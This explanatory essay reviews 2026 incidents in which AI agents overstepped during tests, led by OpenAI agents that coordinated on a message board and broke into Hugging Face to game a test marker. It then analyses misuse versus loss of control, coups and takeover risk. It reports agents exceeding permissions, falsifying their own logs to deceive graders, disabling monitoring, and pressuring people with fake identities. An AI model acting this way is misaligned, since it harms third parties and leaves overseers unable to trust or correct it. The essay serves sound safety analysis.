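On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages on an internal service that other agents also used. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and some found ways onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the attack, but most probably never found the board.

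On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents got the company's servers to run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though the public version has more safeguards.

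### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which left records that investigators could read. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study about 1,300 of these records. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would mark the test.

The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated marker would check how they got each code. Hundreds of them set out to fool the marker. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that might contain clues about the marking.

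The agents were wrong about the marker, and the days they spent breaking into another company were unnecessary. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got the code, so an agent could have received a perfect score just by submitting it.

None of this required hostility towards Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But many of the agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal. Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover real companies, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

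The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed an interest in this, and about 7% had some false entries in their records, all of them small tests. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the deception was aimed at the automated marker, not people, but a false record would also mislead a person who relied on it.

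Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate and far more text than they could read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they didn't catch it lying but can't rule out that it misled them.

### How people found and stopped them

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-based alarm system detected the attack, and that the company then used AI to go through over 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

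On 13 July the company locked out the agents that were still active, though most had already stopped. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down before they could finish. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the shutdown was apparently luck.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July strange activity on OpenAI's internal systems set off an alarm, and a day later its staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in. They stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company had stopped all training and use of the research model.

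OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, another alarm led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the internal service offline, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then the company knew what to look for.

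Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. The new agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the attack damaged

OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also took credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace the credentials.

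The attack could have done far more damage if the agents had altered Hugging Face's public models, because many developers download them. The company found no sign that anyone had done so. According to Hugging Face's later account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. This fits the investigators' view of what the agents were looking for.

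Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the cause. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Other break-ins during tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed faulty test environments. In August Meta confirmed a similar case. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that an outside testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given Meta's model internet access, and the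 model broke into another company and changed its internal systems.

These models had been told to attack something, and a set-up error gave them access to real targets. That makes the cases less alarming than OpenAI's, where agents got around the restrictions. Still, a model that can tell a real company from a practice target ought to stop. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that did. Anthropic considered this a good sign but said it would need more tests to be sure.

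OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour found many more incidents. In Australia, an agent targeted a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The government started a forensic investigation. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

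Such a notice doesn't always mean a break-in, since some of the agents had only left messages on public websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Accounts of the more serious cases conflict. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, OpenAI said that its agents had read public information on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website and that the company had found no evidence of a compromise. But Mint cites a Wall Street Journal report that the agents hacked websites linked to the commission.

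### When nobody had asked for an attack

AI agents have overstepped even when they weren't asked to hack anything. In July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam. In October a Claude model working on a statistics project got past a paywall to collect figures on early voting in Georgia. It saw only totals, not individual voters' records.

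On 20 October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle a task that nobody could complete. It told about 40 of them to get the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and to never stop or give up. It didn't tell them to hack anything. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test, and posed as members of its staff. When the researchers switched them to a copy of the website, some of the agents recognised it as a copy and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

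Also in October, OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work switched off monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*.

### What the British tests found

The companies' disclosures can't show how often agents do this, because they list the cases that went wrong and not the ones that went well. A study by AISI comes closer. It ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents 122 times in security tests with access to the live internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports 19 actions that nobody had approved. These occurred in 10 of the runs, as Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, notes, so the rate was

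10 / 122 ≈ 8.2%.

The tests were permissive and the agents' job was already to attack something, so an agent that books flights should overstep much less often. But even a low rate can produce many incidents. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 tasks (an invented figure) and people give it a million tasks a day, it oversteps 100 times a day.

In another AISI test, Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting malware. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to do such things.

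AISI got a less reassuring result for a newer OpenAI model, this time entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others would install. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. The figures count only completed attacks, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra tried more often or succeeded more often when it tried.

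The table puts the main real-world cases side by side.

| Case | Did a person want the harm? | Was the agent's job to attack something? | Did a set-up error play a part? | Could people stop it? | What did it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, test programs | The agents got past the isolation themselves, but monitoring was missing | Yes, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice | Private code, credentials and some data; rebuilding machines |
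| Anthropic's three break-ins | No | Yes, practice targets | Yes | Yes | Unauthorised access; harmful software on 15 systems |
| Meta's model | No | Yes, a practice target | Yes | Yes | Changes to a company's internal systems |
| Australian Medicare portal | No sign of it | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently | An agent read private files and left others on a server |
| AISI's 122 runs | No | Yes | Internet access was part of the test | Yes, though Mythos 5 was hard to redirect in a similar test | 19 unapproved actions |
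| Epoch AI's website | No, but researchers told the agents never to stop | No | The task was impossible on purpose | Not at the first attempt | Mostly staff time, as far as is known |
| False tip to the police | No | No | The task used real web pages | The website filtered it out | Almost nothing |

### Faulty tests or faulty agents?

Some security specialists see little new in these cases. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents at Hugging Face were unusually fast and independent but used familiar methods, so they call for familiar defenses, such as isolating risky code and limiting what each password can open. Experts cited in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) draw a similar lesson from Anthropic's break-ins.

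Unintended harm is not new in computing. Schneier on Security compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a program that escaped from its author's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. It also raises the question of why OpenAI faces no charges under US anti-hacking law.

The comparison with the Morris worm works for assigning blame, but the worm could only do what its author had written. OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had mentioned and discovered new flaws. They also continued after noting that they had no permission. Better security would have contained them, but we would still need to explain why they tried to escape.

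OpenAI's findings suggest that training was part of the reason. During one training run for the research model, the agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then rewarded this. The agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. This is misalignment in the sense used here, because OpenAI wanted agents that solve hard problems and got agents that were also better at cheating.

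The set-up also mattered. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service, the tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers a kind of attack the company already knew to look for. The result still suggests that the July tests combined nearly everything that makes this behaviour likely: a persistent model, impossible tasks, huge amounts of computing time and few safeguards.

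The two explanations fit different cases. A set-up error explains much of what happened to Anthropic and Meta, whose models were trying to do roughly what testers had asked, but in the wrong place. It explains much less of what happened at Hugging Face, and almost none of the Georgia case, in which a model doing statistics went around a paywall.

### Was this loss of control?

For 11 days, nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew what they were doing. One could argue that this was a loss of control under the European Union's definition, which refers to losing the ability to reliably direct or shut down a model. But OpenAI could still stop the agents. Once its staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests, and they had shut the model down within a week.

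Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and none of the 2026 cases comes close to that. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion in damage, and the known damage at Hugging Face is far below that. The cases were unauthorised actions, some of them serious, and together they prove that AI agents can harm people outside the laboratory when nobody wants them to.

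The agents took over other people's machines and used them as footholds, but the model itself ran on OpenAI's computers, so each agent stopped when OpenAI's run ended. An agent that could keep running somewhere else would be much harder to stop.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the next incident of this kind could be far worse. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and warned that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

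There is some evidence for the devotion. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Some pressed agents with little computing time left to volunteer too. On 11 July, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack, most of them soon after they arrived. Some also collected passwords and access that had no obvious use for their own tasks, which is what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

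But the agents had a very narrow goal. One of the main coordinators took an interest in Hugging Face because its computers might have been connected to the test, and lost interest when other agents found no connection. The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and argued about tactics. The attack faded after their leading coordinators stopped running. OpenAI had also trained the model to cooperate, so its teamwork is weak evidence of how models trained differently would behave.

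Other experts call the forecast about the internet far-fetched. The internet is made up of a vast number of separate networks, so breaking into one company doesn't bring an attacker much closer to controlling the rest. A swarm would also have to keep control of what it took over while people disconnected machines and repaired flaws. At Hugging Face, the agents lost their access within about three days of first running commands there, even though they faced only one company, which didn't know who was attacking it.

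Amodei's fear is about stronger systems, however, and some of the abilities they would need are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's hardest test network less than five months after the Hugging Face attack. The ability to avoid detection seems to be improving much more slowly, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. A swarm that breaks in easily but can't avoid detection could do enormous damage for a few days without keeping control of much of what it broke into.

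Amodei's warning has a date, unlike most warnings about advanced AI. His 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. An uneventful year wouldn't quite refute him either, because he said only that a swarm might be able to do it. A better test is whether agents keep running on outside computers after their developer has tried to shut them down.

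## Are misuse and loss of control really separate?

Misuse is easy to tell from loss of control when a person does most of the work, as when a hacker has a chatbot write a few lines of code. It gets harder as AI systems do more of the work themselves. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk meant as a provocation, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed giving up the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Misalignment is the usual explanation for active loss of control, so his argument applies here too.

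People use a chatbot as a tool, whereas misusing an agent means telling it to do something on its own. After that, Ngo argues, events look much as they would if the agent had picked the harmful goal itself. Only the first step differs, and he doubts that people should sort threats by that step. In the earlier example of a power cut, the electricity company's engineers might not see it.

Events since the talk support Ngo. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 went through much the same stages as the spies who used Claude in 2025, although nobody had sent the agents. Hugging Face locked the agents out before it knew who or what was behind the attack.

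### Coalitions of people and machines

Ngo would replace the distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that are trying to "grab power in illegitimate ways". His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. The humans may be in charge, the AI systems may be, or nobody may know which. He thinks who is in charge usually doesn't matter to anyone trying to stop the coalition.

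Ngo cares more about the coalition's size. People who fear small groups worry about powerful AI spreading too widely, and people who fear governments and large companies worry about a few of them controlling it. He suspects that American Democrats lean towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, though he offers this only as a story. He wants to describe the danger in a way that both camps can accept.

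The idea fits takeover well, but it leaves out many other harms. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may have no interest in power. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to raise a test score. Gradual disempowerment involves no coalition, because people hand over their influence without anyone trying to grab it. People will also disagree about what counts as "illegitimate", since a president who persuades a frightened parliament to grant emergency powers may not have broken any law.

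### Does the same technical work stop both?

Ngo says that developers who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the work they need to prevent misalignment. He gives several examples:

- Developers monitor users to catch misuse and monitor AI systems to catch misalignment, and much of the same software can do both.
- A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when it meets a certain trigger. A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals might also change suddenly. In both cases, researchers have to search for an unknown input that sets off the change.
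- A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. People usually write them, but an AI system could send one to another AI system.

Security specialists have priorities that partly bear him out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society rank the work that would do most for AI security. Third on the list were detailed permissions for AI agents, which limit what an agent can do whoever chose its goal. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing models came eighth. It would hinder a spy who wanted to steal a model, and also a model that tried to copy itself out. But the top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and that can only work on people. (Gekker works for the security company Irregular, which could profit from several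 of the recommendations.)

Ngo's comparison is weaker for testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can check its safeguards against misuse by having its own staff try to misuse the model. If a skilled team with extra advantages can't get dangerous help, an outsider probably can't either. But testers can imitate a criminal more convincingly than a misaligned model, because criminals are people like them, and the model itself may behave well until the test is over. The same equipment may serve for both misuse and misalignment, but a good test result is weaker evidence about misalignment.

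### Does it matter who is in charge?

The political half of Ngo's argument starts from biological weapons. People usually discuss the risk that terrorists might build these with a freely available model, which is a reason not to publish such models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so publication might mainly help the defenders. Both cases are misuse, but they point to opposite policies. Cases of misalignment differ just as much. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a large military relies on.

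Ngo is right that "misuse" is too broad a category to settle a question like whether to publish a model. But that only shows that governments also need to know how powerful the group is, and they can ask about both its size and who leads it.

Who leads the coalition matters most when the authorities think they have won. If people lead it, the police can arrest them, and an obedient AI system will have nobody to give it new orders. If the AI system is in charge, arresting its helpers leaves it free to recruit others. Deleting the system would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop human leaders who could get another one.

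### Agents that nobody can call back

Some cases start as misuse and become loss of control. Imagine an extortionist who releases an agent that copies itself from network to network, locks files and demands payment. The extortionist has told it to ignore anyone who tries to interfere, so that the police can't stop it. At first, the extortionist intends all the harm. A month later a patient dies in a hospital that the agent has attacked, and the extortionist panics and orders it to stop. It ignores the order, as instructed. From then on nobody wants the attacks, and if the copies are hard enough to remove, the case has become one of loss of control.

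Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with someone if its goals match that person's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep up when the person's goals change. The extortionist's agent was only statically aligned, so it kept doing what he had wanted in the first month.

Someone could also free an AI system on purpose. A programmer who believes that the system deserves freedom might copy it to computers abroad and pay to run it there. The programmer intends the loss of control but perhaps none of the harm that follows. That harm depends on what the system then pursues, and a system with no goals of its own might do very little. A different programmer might free the same system in the hope that it would destroy humanity. Because a person frees the system in both cases, a developer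 can't rule them out by showing that its model never tries to escape.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates people who use their own agents to do harm from people who hijack someone else's, for example to get at private information. It also mentions that attackers might hijack an AI company's internal agents to steal its models. The owner of a hijacked agent may think it is misaligned because it disobeys them, when it is actually following the hijacker's instructions.

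### People as an AI system's hands

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, an example in which a person does the physical work without meaning any harm. He said he could easily imagine an AI system "just like tricking a human" into making a dangerous virus and releasing it. He was describing a system with this goal that was much smarter and more strategic than today's.

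Suppose the scientist believes the work will lead to a vaccine. She intends to save lives when she asks for advice, and still does when she makes the virus, although the system is already working towards an outbreak. She might release the virus because the system has told her that it is harmless. Afterwards the police will find a person who made a deadly virus in her own laboratory, which looks like misuse.

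Eric Xing's objection, that many steps must go right to make a virus, applies as much to a deceived scientist as to a terrorist. She has a well-equipped laboratory and a good reason to be in it, which a terrorist may lack, but she would stop if a colleague spotted the danger and told her.

That wouldn't work with a willing accomplice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help copy it out of the company that built it, which they call a combination of misuse and misalignment. Hired helpers fall somewhere in between, since they mainly want the money and may prefer not to ask what the work is for.

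### A coup with obedient machines

In the opposite case, a person intends the outcome and AI systems carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters.

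They describe three things that would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, for example in the army.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve the public, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to the systems they help design.
- A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

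In their fictional example, the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a project to build superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. The military tests the systems, finds nothing wrong and installs them in its drones and tanks. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

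The generals intended to defend the country, but they have lost control of their weapons to Reeves. Reeves controls the weapons completely, so this isn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. It also doesn't fit easily into Shah and colleagues' groups. They define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, but here the head of the development project wants the harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their groups don't cover everything.

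Davidson and colleagues think that coups and AI takeover have similar threat models, and that audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring and better security would help against both. That is close to Ngo's position. But the difference between the two matters when judging whether a coup would be bad overall. Davidson had written that coups deserve attention even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and one reader replied that a coup might then be good news. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a coup would destroy 10% of it and prevent any AI takeover. The coup would then reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

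Another reader objected that most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't rely on them to monitor the AI systems and would have to trust the systems. That would give a misaligned system a very good opportunity to keep the power for itself. It might leave the leader in office for a while because foreign governments prefer to deal with a person. The leader would believe that the coup had succeeded, and it isn't clear whether to call the result a human takeover or an AI takeover.

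### Bad advice in a crisis

People can also take nearly all the actions that lead to a catastrophe none of them wanted. Imagine that a radar station picks up something unusual, an AI system wrongly reports an incoming missile attack, and the generals fire back. The developers wanted the system to give accurate warnings. The generals intended the strike to protect their country and did not mean to start a war over a false alarm.

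The same sequence of events has at least three possible explanations. The system may have misread the radar, which Shah and colleagues would call a mistake. It may have known that the report was false and sent it anyway, which would be misalignment. Or an enemy may have fed it false data, which would be misuse. In all three cases, a general approves the strike, so there is a human in the loop in the engineer's sense, but the general is relying on a false report.

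Automated command systems would not necessarily make war more likely. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* notes that they could lead to more careful decisions in some crises, though they could also make a crisis escalate faster.

### Two scales

These cases differ in how much of the harm a person intended and in how much of the work the machine did.

| Case | How much of the harm did a person intend? | How much of the work did the machine do? |
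|---|---|---|
| A hacker has a chatbot write some code | All of it | A little |
| A leader seizes a state with obedient AI | All of it | Nearly all |
| An extortionist can't call back an agent | The early attacks, but not the later ones | Nearly all |
| A programmer frees an AI system out of sympathy | The escape, but perhaps nothing after it | Little of the escape, but most of what follows |
| Generals act on a false warning | The strike, but not the needless war | Only the warning, if it was a mistake |
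| An AI system tricks a scientist | None | The planning, but not the laboratory work |
| An AI system escapes and nobody can stop it | None | Nearly all |

People usually picture misuse as the hacker in the top row of the chart and loss of control as the escape in the bottom row, which are two of its four corners. The coup is in a third corner, where a person intends everything and machines carry it out. It still counts as misuse, but someone picturing a hacker may not think of it. The false warning and the deceived scientist are near the fourth corner, where people do much of the work but don't want the result.

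Intent has more degrees than the table can show. In Grace (2020), *Misalignment and misuse*, Bob can buy an AI system that will save his business. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. He doesn't want that outcome, but he knowingly accepts it. Grace says the outcome needs both Bob's choice and the system's misaligned goals, and that it could also count as an accident by the legislators who left the decision to him.

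*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes the older terms "accident" and "misuse" on similar grounds. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept a small risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" wrongly suggests that these people intend the harm, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it.

The two scales also don't measure whether anyone can stop what is happening, so they can't distinguish a single unauthorised action from loss of control.

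### Why the origin of the goal still matters

The best reason to keep the distinction is that several ways of preventing harm work only if the goal comes from a person. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but if a system arrives at a harmful goal by itself, there is no request to refuse.

Punishment is similar. Suppose an extortionist expects to make $1 million, has a 30% chance of going to prison and would pay $5 million to stay out. (These numbers are invented.) The expected cost of the crime is

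0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million,

which is more than the gain, so a calculating extortionist stays at home. Prison means nothing to an AI system. It might avoid doing things that would get it shut down, but the same threat gives it a reason to hide what it is doing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses a system that has to make as much money as it legally can and finds loopholes that no human understands. Sanctions can't deter conduct that nobody notices. The alternative is an AI system that treats the law as binding on itself, and nobody knows whether researchers can build one. They would also struggle to tell it apart from a system that had merely learned to pass their tests. The law can still punish the company that built the system, of course.

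*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues that would address part of both dangers. AI agents would refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. Reeves's robots would then refuse to surround the White House. But Reeves is in charge of training them, and training them to refuse reliably is much the same problem as preventing misalignment.

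Motives also help security teams predict who might attack. *AI Integrity* (2026), which looks at who might secretly tamper with AI models, leaves ordinary cybercriminals off its list of likely attackers because they would make little money from tampering. It includes misaligned AI agents, although it judges that current models probably aren't capable enough. Lack of profit would not be a reason to exclude an AI system. For similar reasons, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls an uncontrolled agent a new kind of threat actor, which existing methods for studying attackers may miss because they assume human motives and speed.

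The difference matters even more once developers succeed in making AI systems obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI system far more capable than people could disempower humanity if it were misaligned, and that whoever controlled an aligned one could do the same. An attacker can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else. Developers who make a system reliable therefore reduce the danger of AI taking over, but may make it more likely that people will use the system to take over.

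This depends on whom the system serves. A system that gives weight only to its owner's wishes leaves everyone else at the owner's mercy, whereas one that served all of humanity would not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that today's alignment methods don't guarantee a system that serves everyone, because anyone with enough access to a model can use those methods to change whom it serves. Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's training feedback comes from another AI system, also makes harmful systems easier to train, as its developers acknowledged. A half-aligned system could pose both dangers if it were obedient enough to help an attacker but misaligned enough to seize power later.

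### When people need the distinction

Ngo is mostly right about practical jobs like responding to an attack or securing a model. In the first few hours of an attack, a hospital has to disconnect machines and keep its patients alive, and it doesn't need to know where the attacker's goal came from. A company deciding how to secure its most powerful model can also assume that someone might try to steal it or that the model itself might try to escape.

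The police and the courts need to distinguish misuse from loss of control, because a deceived scientist and a terrorist may have done exactly the same things. People who train AI models also need the distinction, since they have to decide when a model should obey its user. So do forecasters. Criminals' motives change slowly, so past crimes are some guide to future misuse, but they are little help in predicting what a new model will pursue.

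The distinction matters most to anyone deciding who should control a very powerful AI system. Proof that the system would obey every order would greatly ease fears about loss of control, but citizens would still want to know who was giving the orders, because that person could misuse it.

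## Which of the two is more plausible?

Whether misuse or loss of control is more plausible depends on what "plausible" means. If it means that something has happened before, misuse is clearly more plausible. But people also call a danger plausible because foreseeable AI systems could cause it, or because it would be so bad that even a small chance is worrying.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
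| Has it happened? | Yes, spies, thieves and propagandists already use AI | No, agents have taken unauthorised actions, but people stopped them |
| Could foreseeable systems cause it? | Yes, and better systems will help attackers do more | Experts disagree |
| How bad could it be? | Usually limited, though an engineered disease could kill billions and a coup could last for generations | At worst, everyone dies or people permanently lose power |

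Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between risks with "documented harms" and others that are more uncertain but could be severe. Most of the disagreement is about the middle row. You can forecast misuse by imagining today's criminals with next year's model, but to forecast loss of control you have to predict that AI systems will do something they have never done, such as surviving for months while people try to delete them.

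The incidents of 2026 made that prediction easier to believe, but experts still interpret them very differently. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Business Today summarises an analysis by *MIT Technology Review* in which one contributor sees no realistic way for AI with today's abilities to kill everyone. Another is more cautious because some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible.

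### A chain of assumptions

Many sceptics object that extinction by AI needs a long chain of assumptions. The general argument for loss of control, for example, has five steps, from an unintended goal to power that people can't take back. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If each of five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. So someone can find every step quite likely and still think the full sequence probably won't happen. Multiplying the chances is a useful check on a convincing story, since people tend to overrate how likely detailed stories are (the conjunction fallacy).

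The multiplication only works, though, if each percentage is the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second always follows the first. The chance of both is then 50%, not 25%. An AI system that can plan for months is probably also better at hiding what it is doing, so anyone who estimates the steps separately may get a total that is too low. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If AI systems openly resist correction and do a lot of damage, frightened governments may act before any system gains lasting power.

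The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Grace outlines the argument in three steps: people build AI systems that pursue goals, the goals are bad, and systems with bad goals take control of the future. If each step has an 80% chance, the overall chance is 51% with three steps, 33% with five and 26% with six, though all three versions describe much the same event. With twenty steps it falls to about 1%. You could make almost anything look unlikely this way. A posted letter goes through at least twenty steps, and it usually arrives because each step works more than 99% of the time. Splitting an argument helps only if the person doing it is willing to give some steps very high probabilities.

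Several routes may also lead to the same end. If there were five independent routes to a catastrophe with a 3% chance each, the chance that at least one of them happened would be

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The routes to an AI catastrophe aren't independent. If they all need AI far more capable than people, their combined probability can't be higher than the chance that someone builds such AI.

The sceptics' argument applies to misuse as well, since a terrorist who wants to make a biological weapon also has to get many things right. But many people can try. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an AI model, but these aren't independent attempts because the copies share the same goals and weaknesses.

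### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of such a chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

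| Step | Probability | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Sets of specialised tools may do the same work |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Ordinary testing may reveal many of the problems |
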